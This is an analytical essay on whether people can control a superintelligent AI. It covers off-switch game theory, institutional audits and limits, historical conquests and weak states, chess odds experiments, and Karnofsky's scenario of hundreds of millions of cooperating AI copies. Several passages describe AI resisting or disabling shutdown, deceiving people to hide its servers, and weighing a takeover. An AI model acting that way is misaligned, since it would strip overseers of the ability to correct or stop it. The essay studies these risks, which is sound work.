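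Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the result for any set of beliefs about the action's value. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The gain equals the expected benefit from good outcomes or the expected harm from bad ones, whichever is smaller. In the example these are 6 and 4, so waiting raises the expected value from 2 to 6, a gain of 4. The robot learns from the person's choice whether the action is good, so the result is a case of the general rule that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off.

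They also consider a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] is the average amount by which it rises as the action becomes more valuable. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and her decisions follow what is actually good for her. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she intervened at random. A robot that thinks its supervisor interrupts at random therefore has no reason to leave the switch alone.

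This result refutes the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being switched off. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give an example that strongly supports their critics. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler would probably press the switch for bad reasons. People might be in much the same position as the toddler when dealing with a superintelligence. The robot would then have less reason to defer to people as its ability grew, which is when they would most need it to defer.

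Russell's side can say that the uncertainty is about what people want, which people know better than a machine does. A superintelligent surgeon might predict the result of an operation perfectly without knowing whether this patient would accept the risk. That seems right for decisions about one's own life, but a person judging a plan to rebuild a country's electricity supply may have no idea whether she should want it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a later paper, makes the assumption of better human knowledge explicit. In its model, Nature chooses the action's value, and the human knows that value but the robot does not.

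Another limit is that, in the 2016 game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself. Designers also can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants does less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of options it has to choose from, so a company that wants a more useful product has some reason to make it more confident. The robot in the game also already has the right objective, which is the person's good, whatever that turns out to be. LeCun's critics say nobody has solved the problem of putting that objective into a trained system.

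### Software that outperforms its owners

One objection, mentioned earlier, is that owning superior software does not generally take power away from people. Spreadsheets, for example, calculate far better than accountants do, but they have not taken control of accountants' firms. The objection comes from an AI Impacts page written mainly by Grace, and it is based on long experience rather than a guess about minds that don't exist yet.

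The comparison with a spreadsheet is weak because a spreadsheet has no plans. It does nothing when nobody is using it, and it has no reason to stop an accountant from deleting it. A system that pursues aims over months would have plans, which is the one difference that matters for control.

Grace's longer essay offers a way to rescue the objection by treating having goals as a matter of degree. The scale runs from a thermostat, through a thermostat that also operates the windows, to a machine that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Customers want something well short of that last machine. Grace imagines a household robot made of a vast number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", which tidies the house reliably but never looks for strange new ways to do it. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who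 promote the company's success in unexpected ways. If extreme pursuit of a goal is bad for customers, developers have a commercial reason to avoid building machines that do it. Grace thinks developers will still make machines more goal-directed than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

Since she wrote that in 2022, companies have begun to sell agents that plan and carry out hours of work, so there is clearly demand for some planning. That isn't yet demand for a system with ambitions of its own. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game won't spend the time raising money for better training, and an agent that cares only about today's task has similarly little reason to seek lasting power. The software objection therefore applies only to systems whose aims end with the task.

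Grace also doubts that a more intelligent machine would achieve much by itself. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because of the society he belongs to. Even with the mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. An AI with no property, wages or legal standing would start with little access to what society can do, and people could refuse to grant it more. People would also have AI tools, which would narrow the gap, although Grace expects AI agents to keep an advantage in situations that change quickly.

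This is persuasive about a machine somewhat more capable than the best human, which is how Grace defines "superhuman" in her essay. A superintelligence is by definition far more capable than that, and a developer might run many copies at once, which would be more like adding a rival society than adding one von Neumann. Grace accepts that quantity matters, and writes that AI systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations probably could take over. She concludes that the danger is a reasonable concern, but that nobody has shown disaster to be overwhelmingly likely.

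### Control through institutions

Most people rely on auditors, regulators and the ability to move their money to protect them from their bank, not on outwitting it themselves. Some researchers think that controlling AI will work in a similar way, and that it is misleading to picture it as a contest between one human mind and one superior machine.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that people can keep control of the AI they build. They present the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as a separate species. If AI is a technology that organisations use, then organisations can limit its permissions and audit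 its work, and their staff don't need to be cleverer than the AI to do so. For example, a hospital might let an agent order supplies worth up to £500, require a signature above that, and have somebody check a sample of the orders each month.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, reaches a similar view from his experience of government. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* summarises his 2022 paper, which groups intelligent machines with bureaucracies and markets, all of which people created to process more information than any individual could. Danzig argues that certifying a machine once, as a factory certifies a boiler, won't be enough if it keeps learning. Its owners will have to supervise it as they supervise staff, with probation, regular audits, wider responsibilities if it does well, and removal if it does badly.

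How consistently an AI agent performs matters more than how impressive its credentials are. In February 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and others proposed that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). An agent that gets 95% of invoices right may be manageable if its errors are always in foreign-currency invoices, but dangerous if they could be in any invoice.

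In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that governments should favour resilience over restrictions on what companies may release. Resilience here means many ordinary measures that help society withstand misuse and accidents. According to the commentator Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, they count as extraordinary those interventions that restrict activity because of anticipated harms rather than harms that have occurred, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. Narayanan and Kapoor also try to explain why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, a reluctance that is awkward for any proposal that relies on such investment.

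*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises the approach, arguing that even if AI's impacts arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is like past technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. Slow adoption would help, because institutions learn slowly. In Danzig's own comparison, the controls on markets and bureaucracies developed alongside them over centuries. But a £500 limit on a purchasing agent works only if the agent can't get round it, however slowly hospitals adopt such agents.

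The most serious reply is that competition rewards those who loosen the limits on their AI. Suppose one insurer's staff take a week to review each large claim its AI approves, while a rival pays out in a minute. Customers will move to the rival, and the careful insurer will wonder whether it needs all those reviews. The same pressure acts on developers. Kolt (2024) notes that the leading laboratories face strong pressure to outdo one another and are unlikely to bear the social cost of any harm their systems cause. Mohseni models a population of AI systems in which those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. In this model, aligned systems last only while misaligned ones are reliably penalised, whether because monitors catch them, developers retire them or customers leave.

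Competition can also help people keep control. Grace observes that an AI whose values nobody can verify makes a poor employee, and a firm may pay more for one it can trust. This works best when the customer both suffers the harm and notices it. Clients will soon drop an accounting agent that loses their money, but they may favour one that helps them cheat everybody else, so markets alone won't keep the limits in place. Mohseni's result counts against relying on markets, but it is almost an argument for Danzig's kind of supervision, provided that the supervisors can recognise misalignment.

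### Employing people who know more

A patient who agrees to surgery usually can't judge whether she needs it. Economists call her the principal, because she delegates the task, and the surgeon the agent, who carries it out and often knows more about it. Principal-agent theory is about how she can still get good service. She might pay partly by results, get a second opinion or choose a surgeon with a reputation to lose, and the law allows her to sue. Similar arrangements let people with no legal training employ lawyers, mostly to their benefit. The professions probably couldn't exist if knowing less than the people we hire meant losing control of them.

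Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an artificial agent could be easier to manage than a human employee in one way. An employee has interests of her own, such as working less for more money, while a machine has no built-in conflict with its owner. Conflict with a machine arises because nobody can specify the right reward for every situation in advance. Economists know this problem well from contracts that don't cover every eventuality.

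Companies are a bigger example, since they are more capable than any one customer and their aims differ from ours. Grace rewrites the standard argument for AI catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI" and finds that most of it still holds, though hardly anyone expects corporations to destroy humanity. AI Impacts suggests that people could manage AI systems as they manage companies, by keeping track of which ones deserve trust and making them compete for customers.

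The obvious reply is that surgeons and lawyers are individually weak and live under the same law as their clients. A crooked lawyer can go to prison, can't make ten thousand copies of himself, and needs the cooperation of clerks and judges who may report him. Corporations consist of people, some of whom will refuse to do terrible things or will tell a newspaper about them. Grace suggests this difference herself and says it belongs in the argument about AI. Second opinions from copies of the same system also lose much of their value, because the copies may share a fault or an interest in hiding it.

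A better comparison for the pessimist is a child monarch, who is in much the same position as Cotra's eight-year-old heir. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* uses the example of Henry VI of England, who became king as a baby. Henry began to rule for himself in his teens, partly because the lords on his council kept one another in check. So rivalry among more capable agents can protect the weaker person they act for. But each of those lords had a use for a living king, and their rivalry might not have protected him if they had needed neither him nor one another.

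People could try to bring AI systems under the same law as themselves. Mohseni describes the view of the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks a law that all parties accept matters more than shared values. Hanson thinks people could then live on the income from what they own, as retired people already do among younger and more energetic neighbours. Mohseni answers that without alignment, such arrangements are good for people only while they have something the AI needs or can do it serious harm. The police and the courts protect pensioners, but a superintelligence might not need to fear either.

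### Where the two sides part

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. LeCun, like Hinton, expects AI to surpass people. Russell and Yudkowsky agree that a capable machine with an ordinary goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. Nobody on either side thinks an off switch is useful if the machine can disable it, and LeCun accepts that containment matters, since he blames recent incidents on bad containment. He also told TIME that making powerful systems safe would be a long and arduous process.

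LeCun expects progress to be gradual, with time to find faults and repair them. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Aircraft became safe largely because investigators could study each crash and engineers could then change the design. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, expect that people would have no chance to correct a mistake with a superintelligence.

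All five arguments for control depend at some step on people being able to tell when something has gone wrong. Developers must notice when training has produced the wrong aim, and the person at Russell's off switch must be right often enough for the machine to do better by waiting for their decision. Owners of software must notice if it starts to pursue plans of its own. Danzig's probation works only if an unsuitable employee shows his faults in time and the employer can still dismiss him, and much the same is true of a bad surgeon or lawyer. Those who believe in human control expect that people will notice a superintelligence's faults in time and still be able to stop it. Their opponents expect at least one of these conditions to fail.

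## The analogy to weak states and the record of states

People who doubt that humans could control a superintelligence often compare humanity to a weak country dealing with a strong one. Countries have long fought and bargained with one another, so the comparison can be checked against history. But the comparison can be read in two ways, and evidence for one reading may have little bearing on the other.

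### Two readings

In the first reading, humanity is like a weaker state dealing with one that has more military and economic power. People would not decide the aims of a far more capable AI, just as Bolivia does not decide the foreign policy of the United States. Humans and the AI are separate parties from the start.

On the second reading, humanity is a fragile state, one that cannot enforce its own rules on powerful groups inside its borders. Lebanon has an army, courts and a seat at the United Nations, yet for decades its governments could not make the armed movement Hezbollah give up its weapons. Sudan's government built up a militia, the Rapid Support Forces, to fight rebels, and in 2023 the militia went to war with the regular army. On this reading, people would still own the AI systems and pass laws about them, but the laws would not change what the systems did.

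A weaker state can try to keep its distance from a stronger one, but a fragile state often can't avoid a group it cannot command, because that group may supply its revenue or protect its ministers. The second reading therefore fits a gradual handover better than a sudden seizure.

It also matters whether the weaker party wants to direct the stronger one or only to stay out of its control. Finland never directed the Soviet Union, its neighbour, but it kept its parliament and market economy throughout the Cold War. People who want to control an AI are asking for more than Finland had.

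### What decided the famous conquests

The Norman conquest of England is an odd example of the strong defeating the weak, because Normandy was smaller and poorer than England. At Hastings in 1066, the two armies were probably of similar size. William had archers and mounted knights as well as infantry, while the English fought on foot. He was also lucky in his timing, because King Harold had beaten a Norwegian invasion near York less than three weeks earlier and had marched his tired army south. Harold died in the battle, and nobody else rallied the country. Disease played little part, and William had few English allies at first, although many bishops and nobles soon submitted to him. He made the conquest permanent by building castles, devastating the rebellious north and giving most of the land to his followers.

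Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Their steel weapons, horses and guns were a great help in open battle, but in the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. When he took the city a year later, Spaniards made up a small fraction of his army. The Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs supplied tens of thousands of fighters, as well as food and porters. By then smallpox had killed a great many of the city's defenders, including the new emperor. Cortés almost certainly could not have won without his allies, and smallpox made the victory much easier.

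Francisco Pizarro had only 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532. He won through surprise, horses and steel. The capture mattered so much because the empire took its orders from one man and kept obeying him while he was a prisoner. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother, which began after their father died, probably in an epidemic. Many on the losing side joined the Spaniards, as did peoples the Incas had conquered. Even so, an independent Inca court survived in the mountains until 1572.

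Superior weapons mattered most in the partition of Africa. The European powers agreed on rules for dividing the continent in 1884–85, and by 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia remained independent. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and artillery killed some 10,000 Sudanese and lost about 50 men. For centuries, malaria had killed so many newcomers that Europeans mostly stayed on the coast until they began to take quinine regularly. Local allies were again essential, and most soldiers in the colonial armies were Africans. Ethiopia stayed independent because its emperor, Menelik II, bought modern rifles and artillery from rival European suppliers and used them to defeat Italy at Adwa in 1896.

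The political scientist Tanisha Fazal points out in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that a weak state's survival also depended partly on how strong states regarded it. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian countries that had only commercial treaties with the imperial powers were more likely to disappear than countries in Latin America and the Middle East, where the same powers kept embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it later conquered both.

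William, Cortés and Pizarro each had fewer people behind them than the society they conquered. If strength means population and troops, these are victories of the weak over the strong, so they count against the first reading as people usually state it. But they should not reassure anyone who worries about AI, because they show that a small party with surprise and skill can take over a much larger one by exploiting its divisions. These conquests are also famous because they succeeded, so they can't tell us how often small expeditions succeed. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, hoping to repeat what Cortés had done, and four of them survived.

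### The East India Company in Bengal

The best-known example supporting the second reading began in 1717, when the Mughal emperor allowed the English East India Company to trade in Bengal without paying customs duties. The Company's employees also claimed this exemption for their private trade, which cost the province revenue. The Company fortified its base at Calcutta and kept its own soldiers. In 1756 the nawab, Bengal's ruler, captured Calcutta after failing to make the Company stop building fortifications. Robert Clive retook the city, and in June 1757 he defeated the nawab at Plassey with about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000.

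Most of the nawab's army never fought. Clive had made a deal beforehand with one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, and Bengali bankers who wanted a new ruler supported the plot. About two-thirds of Clive's own troops were Indian. The Company was better drilled and had good artillery, but the conspiracy decided the outcome. Disease did not help the Company, since Bengal's climate killed many Europeans.

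The Company made Mir Jafar nawab, collected an enormous payment from him, and in 1760 replaced him with Mir Qasim, who was much less obedient. Mir Qasim moved his capital further from Calcutta and trained an army on European lines. He also abolished internal customs duties for everyone, so the Company's traders lost their advantage. The Company went to war over this and defeated him and his allies, among them the Mughal emperor, at Buxar in 1764. The next year the emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and the nawab remained responsible for criminal justice. The Company used the taxes to fund the army that kept the nawab powerless.

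The nawabs lost power in roughly the way the second reading describes. They kept their title and court throughout, and no single concession looked like a transfer of sovereignty. Mir Qasim understood the problem and chose sensible remedies, but by then the Company could beat any army he could raise.

The British Parliament eventually brought the Company under control. It began to regulate the Company in 1773 and ended its rule in India in 1858, after the rebellion of 1857, though the people of Bengal gained no control from the change. Parliament could control the Company because it had more force, and the Company's directors and shareholders lived mostly within Parliament's reach.

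### How often the weaker side wins a war

Famous conquests are a poor sample, so a more complete list of wars is more useful. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) examined wars since 1800 that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He measured each side's strength as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept only the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

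The ratio before halving is thus at least ten to one. Because this ratio is the population ratio multiplied by the troop ratio, a country would qualify with only 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many troops as its opponent. Many of the gaps were far larger. In Vietnam, the United States had about ten times as many people and ten times as many troops as North Vietnam, which gives an adjusted ratio of about 53 to one once allied forces are included.

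Arreguín-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, covers 200 such wars up to 2003. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, but it did much worse in later periods.

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side | Weaker side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 16 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 15 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 22 | 51.2% |

The 2001 study counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, so "won" overstates how well the weaker side did. This matters less than it seems for a question about control, because a strong state stuck in a stalemate has not got its way. A bigger problem is that the list contains only actual wars. It omits cases where a weak government gave in to a threat or a strong government decided not to risk an attack.

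The political scientist Andrew Mack had earlier argued that weaker sides win because they have more at stake. They are fighting for survival, while the stronger side's public can tire of a distant war and force its leaders to give up. Arreguín-Toft replies that strong states often convince themselves that their survival is at stake too, as Britain did in the South African War of 1899–1902. He adds that Mack's theory doesn't explain why outcomes would change over time.

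His own explanation depends on how the two sides fight. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army. An indirect approach aims to break its will, through guerrilla warfare by the weaker side or attacks on civilians by the stronger. When both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the difference in strength, and the stronger side won 76% of these wars. When the approaches differ, the weaker side can avoid battles it would lose and wait for its opponent to give up. It won 63% of those wars, which lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years when both sides used the same approach.

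This explains individual wars better than it explains the trend. Wars in which the two sides took different approaches rose from about 6% of all wars in the first half-century to 22% in the last. If the weaker side had won each kind of war at its average rate throughout, that shift would have raised its share of victories from about 26% to 33%. Its share actually rose from 12% to 51%, so other things must have changed too. These may include the spread of nationalism and modern small arms, and the rivalry between the superpowers, which armed each other's enemies.

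Guerrilla warfare also depends on the stronger side's restraint, because the fighters leave their families and farms where it can reach them. In March 1900 the Boer commanders in South Africa chose to fight on as guerrillas, partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps. In the Caucasus, Russia failed for decades to defeat mountain fighters who attacked its columns and then hid in the beech forests of Chechnya. It eventually cut down the forests and shelled the mountain strongholds with heavy artillery until resistance collapsed in 1859. An opponent that did not care what happened to the population could have done the same much sooner.

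North Vietnam made the United States leave, but it never had any say in how Americans governed themselves. In nearly every victory in the table, the weaker side likewise gained no say in how the stronger side was governed. The statistics show that the stronger side does not always get its way, but they are consistent with the narrower claim that weaker states do not control stronger ones.

### How small states influence and outlast large ones

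Weaker states come closer to control when they bargain. They need leverage, which is something they can withhold from the other party, or some harm they can do to it, if the two fail to agree. Iceland has no army and had about 220,000 people in 1975, when it claimed exclusive fishing rights up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Britain sent frigates to protect its trawlers. Iceland's patrol boats cut the trawlers' nets, and its government hinted that it might close the NATO base from which the Americans watched Soviet submarines. Britain gave way in 1976. Its navy was far stronger, but it could not use most of that strength against an ally in a fishing dispute.

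In a 1971 article, "The Big Influence of Small Allies", Robert Keohane described how small allies get their way in Washington. James updates his account in *Influencing the United States* and sorts the tactics into bargaining, lobbying (including through emigrant communities) and bonding, which means building political and institutional ties with the larger country. Long, in *Small States, Great Power?*, sorts small states' power by its source. A state may have something valuable of its own, such as a well-placed harbour, or it may gain power by influencing a great power or acting together with other small states.

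This influence is real and sometimes lasts for decades, but it usually concerns particular decisions that matter more to the small state than to the large one. Iceland could make Britain give up some fishing grounds, but not its nuclear weapons. The tactics also work only if the stronger state values the relationship, and lobbying works only where outsiders can reach its legislators or officials.

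Small states are also much more likely to survive than they once were. Fazal defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. She finds that from 1816 to 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, when there were about a third as many states as there are now. At the same rate per state, today's world would lose about one a year. Roughly a quarter of all states in that period died violently. Since 1945 such deaths have been rare. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to absorb Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out. The American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq count as state deaths under her definition, but did not change the countries' borders.

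Power doesn't seem to explain which states survived. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) found that power was weakly linked to survival. She argues that the states in most danger were buffer states, caught between two rivals that each feared the other would take the territory first. Poland is the standard example, since Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it up between 1772 and 1795.

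Fazal attributes the change after 1945 mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States wrote into the UN Charter and helped to enforce. She adds that nuclear weapons made great powers more careful, and that trade gave countries access to resources they might once have seized. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, doubts that the norm had much effect. His more complete data show that attempts to take whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained common. States now tend to seize small, thinly populated areas without a garrison and hope to avoid a war. A norm against taking territory should have discouraged these seizures too, so he thinks states are avoiding war rather than conquest itself. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), a book by Lemke that also covers unrecognised territories such as Somaliland finds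 that the post-1945 norm of sovereignty seems to have protected them more than it protected recognised states, which also weakens the case for the norm.

On either account, small states are safer because of how strong states deal with one another, not because of their own strength. Strong states can therefore take that safety away. Fazal (2025) writes in *Conquests Are Back* that the norm against conquest is crumbling, with Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as the worst recent violation. Weak states do have one resource, nationalist resistance, that doesn't depend on the goodwill of strong states. About half the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones did.

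Protection from invasion has sometimes made states more fragile internally. Fazal cites research by Boaz Atzili suggesting that rulers who don't have to fear invasion can neglect their armies and institutions. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because no neighbour was likely to annex his country. A state can therefore be quite secure on the first reading and still fail badly on the second.

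### Governments, armies and companies

Almost any army could overthrow its government, but armies in established democracies hardly ever try. In April 1951, during the Korean War, President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, one of the country's most celebrated soldiers. MacArthur gave up his command, went home and addressed Congress. Control of the armed forces is much less secure elsewhere. Soldiers have seized power in dozens of countries since 1950, including Myanmar in 2021 and Niger in 2023.

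Governments often keep control of their armies partly because rebel generals depend on thousands of soldiers who may refuse to follow them. In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from granting Algeria independence. De Gaulle broadcast an appeal for obedience, which conscripts heard on their radios, and many of them refused to follow the generals. The revolt collapsed within days. Governments improve their chances of keeping control by managing pay and promotion and by keeping the police separate from the army, but these measures work best where officers already believe they should obey.

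States and large companies are a closer test of whether people can control a superior intelligence than armies are, because an army is stronger than the ministers who command it but not cleverer. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, uses them to answer Hinton's claim that less intelligent beings almost never control more intelligent ones. Bowkis treats nation states and corporations as agents with superhuman abilities, since they pool the knowledge and skills of many people, and argues that humanity has steered them mostly to its own benefit. The political theorist David Runciman makes a similar comparison in his 2023 book *The Handover*, where he describes states and corporations as artificial agents to which people handed many decisions long before AI.

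Bowkis concedes that this control is imperfect, and that people have managed it only by getting another body of similar power to apply rewards and penalties. A user who dislikes how a social media company handles false information can do almost nothing about it alone, but the European Union can pass a law. Parliament's treatment of the East India Company is another example. Somebody must then control the controlling body. Citizens of a democracy do this through elections and courts, while citizens of North Korea have no way to do it. So the example answers Hinton if he means that such control never happens, but it gives no assurance that it will happen in a new case.

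### When the weaker party keeps some control

Greater strength is a large advantage, and hardly any weaker state has directed a stronger one for long. But strength alone predicts outcomes poorly, so it helps to ask whether the weaker party can withhold what the stronger one wants. Iceland could do this with the United States, because the Americans needed its permission to use the base there. Atahualpa, who could not withhold what the Spaniards wanted, filled a room with gold as his ransom, and they executed him once they had it.

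Unity also matters. Cortés and Clive won with the help of local people who hated their rulers more than they feared the newcomers, while the French generals failed because their own side was divided. Outside powers can rescue a weak state, as they rescued Kuwait, but Poland's neighbours found it more profitable to divide it among themselves. The weaker party must also act while it still has the means, which Mir Qasim no longer had when he became nawab.

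These conditions can change quickly. Italy invaded Ethiopia again in 1935, this time with aircraft and poison gas, while the League of Nations did little to help. Ethiopia lost the independence it had defended at Adwa, and its emperor did not return until 1941, when British troops and Ethiopian fighters drove the Italians out.

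## Why the analogy to weak states is contested

Someone can accept that weak states seldom direct strong ones and still deny that this tells us much about AI. Strong states surpass weak ones in money, soldiers and weapons, whereas a superintelligence would surpass people in thinking. People would have built the superintelligence, which favours human control, but it might lack the reasons that strong states have for leaving weak ones alone, which counts against human control.

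### Intelligence and power

The United States is more powerful than Bolivia, but not because Americans are cleverer. If power comes mostly from things other than intelligence, a new superintelligence might start out with little power, like a brilliant refugee who arrives without money or papers.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends roughly this view in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains. By that definition, he says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, so the definition must confuse intelligence with power. Presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their authority and cooperate with them, while physicists run almost nothing. Developers mostly train AI to be good at jobs such as programming, and Patel sees only a weak connection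 between that kind of skill and power.

A reader of the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site replied that intelligence still matters even if power also requires charisma and a taste for risk, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. A superintelligence would by definition also be very persuasive, and persuasion is one way to gain the cooperation that Patel has in mind.

Patel doubts that intelligence gives a single mind much power, but he agrees that it matters a great deal to whole societies. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire. So Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doesn't expect one AI to outwit the world. If he is right, a sudden seizure of power is less likely, but a gradual handover is still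 possible.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players can measure how many resources an advantage in skill is worth by playing with "odds", where a much stronger player starts the game without some of their pieces.

For *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played against Stockfish 14, a chess program far better than any human. titotal was rated about 1100 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A master is rated about 2200, and Stockfish was rated about 3549. On equal terms, titotal's nominal chance of winning was one in 1.3 million.

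| What Stockfish gave up | titotal's extra material | Games titotal won |
|---|---|---|
| A rook | 14% | about 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% |
| Its queen | 30% | about 90% |

The method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible, until little was left to oppose the extra queen. An extra rook helped much less because a rook stays shut in a corner for most of the opening. By the time it came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the advantage. The samples were small, with ten games at queen odds and about fifty at rook odds.

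Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity facing a superior AI to an amateur chess player facing a grandmaster. In reply, titotal argues that an amateur with an extra queen can beat a grandmaster, and that some tasks are too hard for any intelligence if the other side has enough resources.

Later results have badly weakened the evidence from the experiment. Volunteers on another program, Leela Chess Zero, have trained versions of it to play with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which the program gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight. By the usual count, that left the program six points behind, the same deficit as with the two missing bishops. The contest offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive fast games.

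With about three minutes per player, the program scored over 86% in its first 300 or so games, against several international masters and a grandmaster. The organiser then allowed an extra second per move, and masters and grandmasters played more than 400 further games. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished ahead of the program, 20 to 14. The next best player lost 25 to 32.

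Readers of the forum version, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, suggest that Stockfish did so much worse because it assumes its opponent will reply perfectly, so it doesn't try to exploit human weaknesses, and because its training did not include games that begin without a queen. The odds version of Leela often steered towards blocked positions where people could not find a way to win without giving material back.

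Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who organised the contest, is sure that the program's results would get noticeably worse with every extra minute of thinking time, much as AI lost its lead in persuasion when researchers slowed it down. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* adds that public statistics probably overstate the program's strength, because people who start winning often stop or move on to harder odds.

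People given a large enough handicap can still beat any chess program. But the handicap that looked sufficient against Stockfish was far too small against a program trained to win from behind, so estimates of how much advantage humanity needs could also be far too low. People must also know how to use their advantage. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, thinks an extra knight is worth about a thousand rating points to a player near international-master level, but only about fifty to an average eight-year-old.

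Chess is a poor model of a real conflict, as titotal accepts, because the pieces can't change sides and neither player can hide an army or invent a new weapon. In the real world, these possibilities favour the cleverer party. But a rogue AI that people caught early might still depend on them for electricity, and it would struggle to stop a missile heading for its data centre. One reader objected that a capable AI would not let people discover it at its weakest. That seems right about an AI that already plans better than people do, but less capable systems may give themselves away first.

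### Several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AI could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates, and assuming the system arrives around 2036, he calculates that the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

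That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, so their number might grow quickly. If each copy needs ten times the computing power Cotra estimated, there will be a tenth as many at the start, which is still a great many skilled workers.

Karnofsky expects that such a large population of AIs would find somewhere to run its servers where people could not switch them off, for example by persuading or deceiving people into renting property for it. He also does not think people are safe just because many rival companies and governments have AI. If the systems cooperate against humans, the danger depends on their total strength compared with ours.

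Numbers alone do not bring power. In 1900 fewer than 200,000 British people ruled almost 300 million Indians, who had no way of acting together against them. Copies of one AI might find it much easier to act together, because they would have the same training and probably the same aims. But Karnofsky only assumes that they would cooperate against people, so that he can ask what would happen if they did. His argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a merely human-level AI must be harmless, but it leaves open whether the copies would want to fight.

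### An opponent that people built

People shape an AI by training it, whereas a weak state such as Bolivia usually deals with a strong one, such as the United States, whose interests are already formed. This difference clearly favours human control.

Training doesn't have to succeed completely to be useful. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a world where power is spread among many parties and developers have given an AI some inhibitions and partly suitable values. Such an AI would have to weigh what it would gain from a takeover, how likely it was to succeed and how well it would do without one. A weak state can influence a strong one's calculation only through offers and threats. Developers can also influence what the AI wants, so an AI with rather imperfect values might still prefer to leave people in charge.

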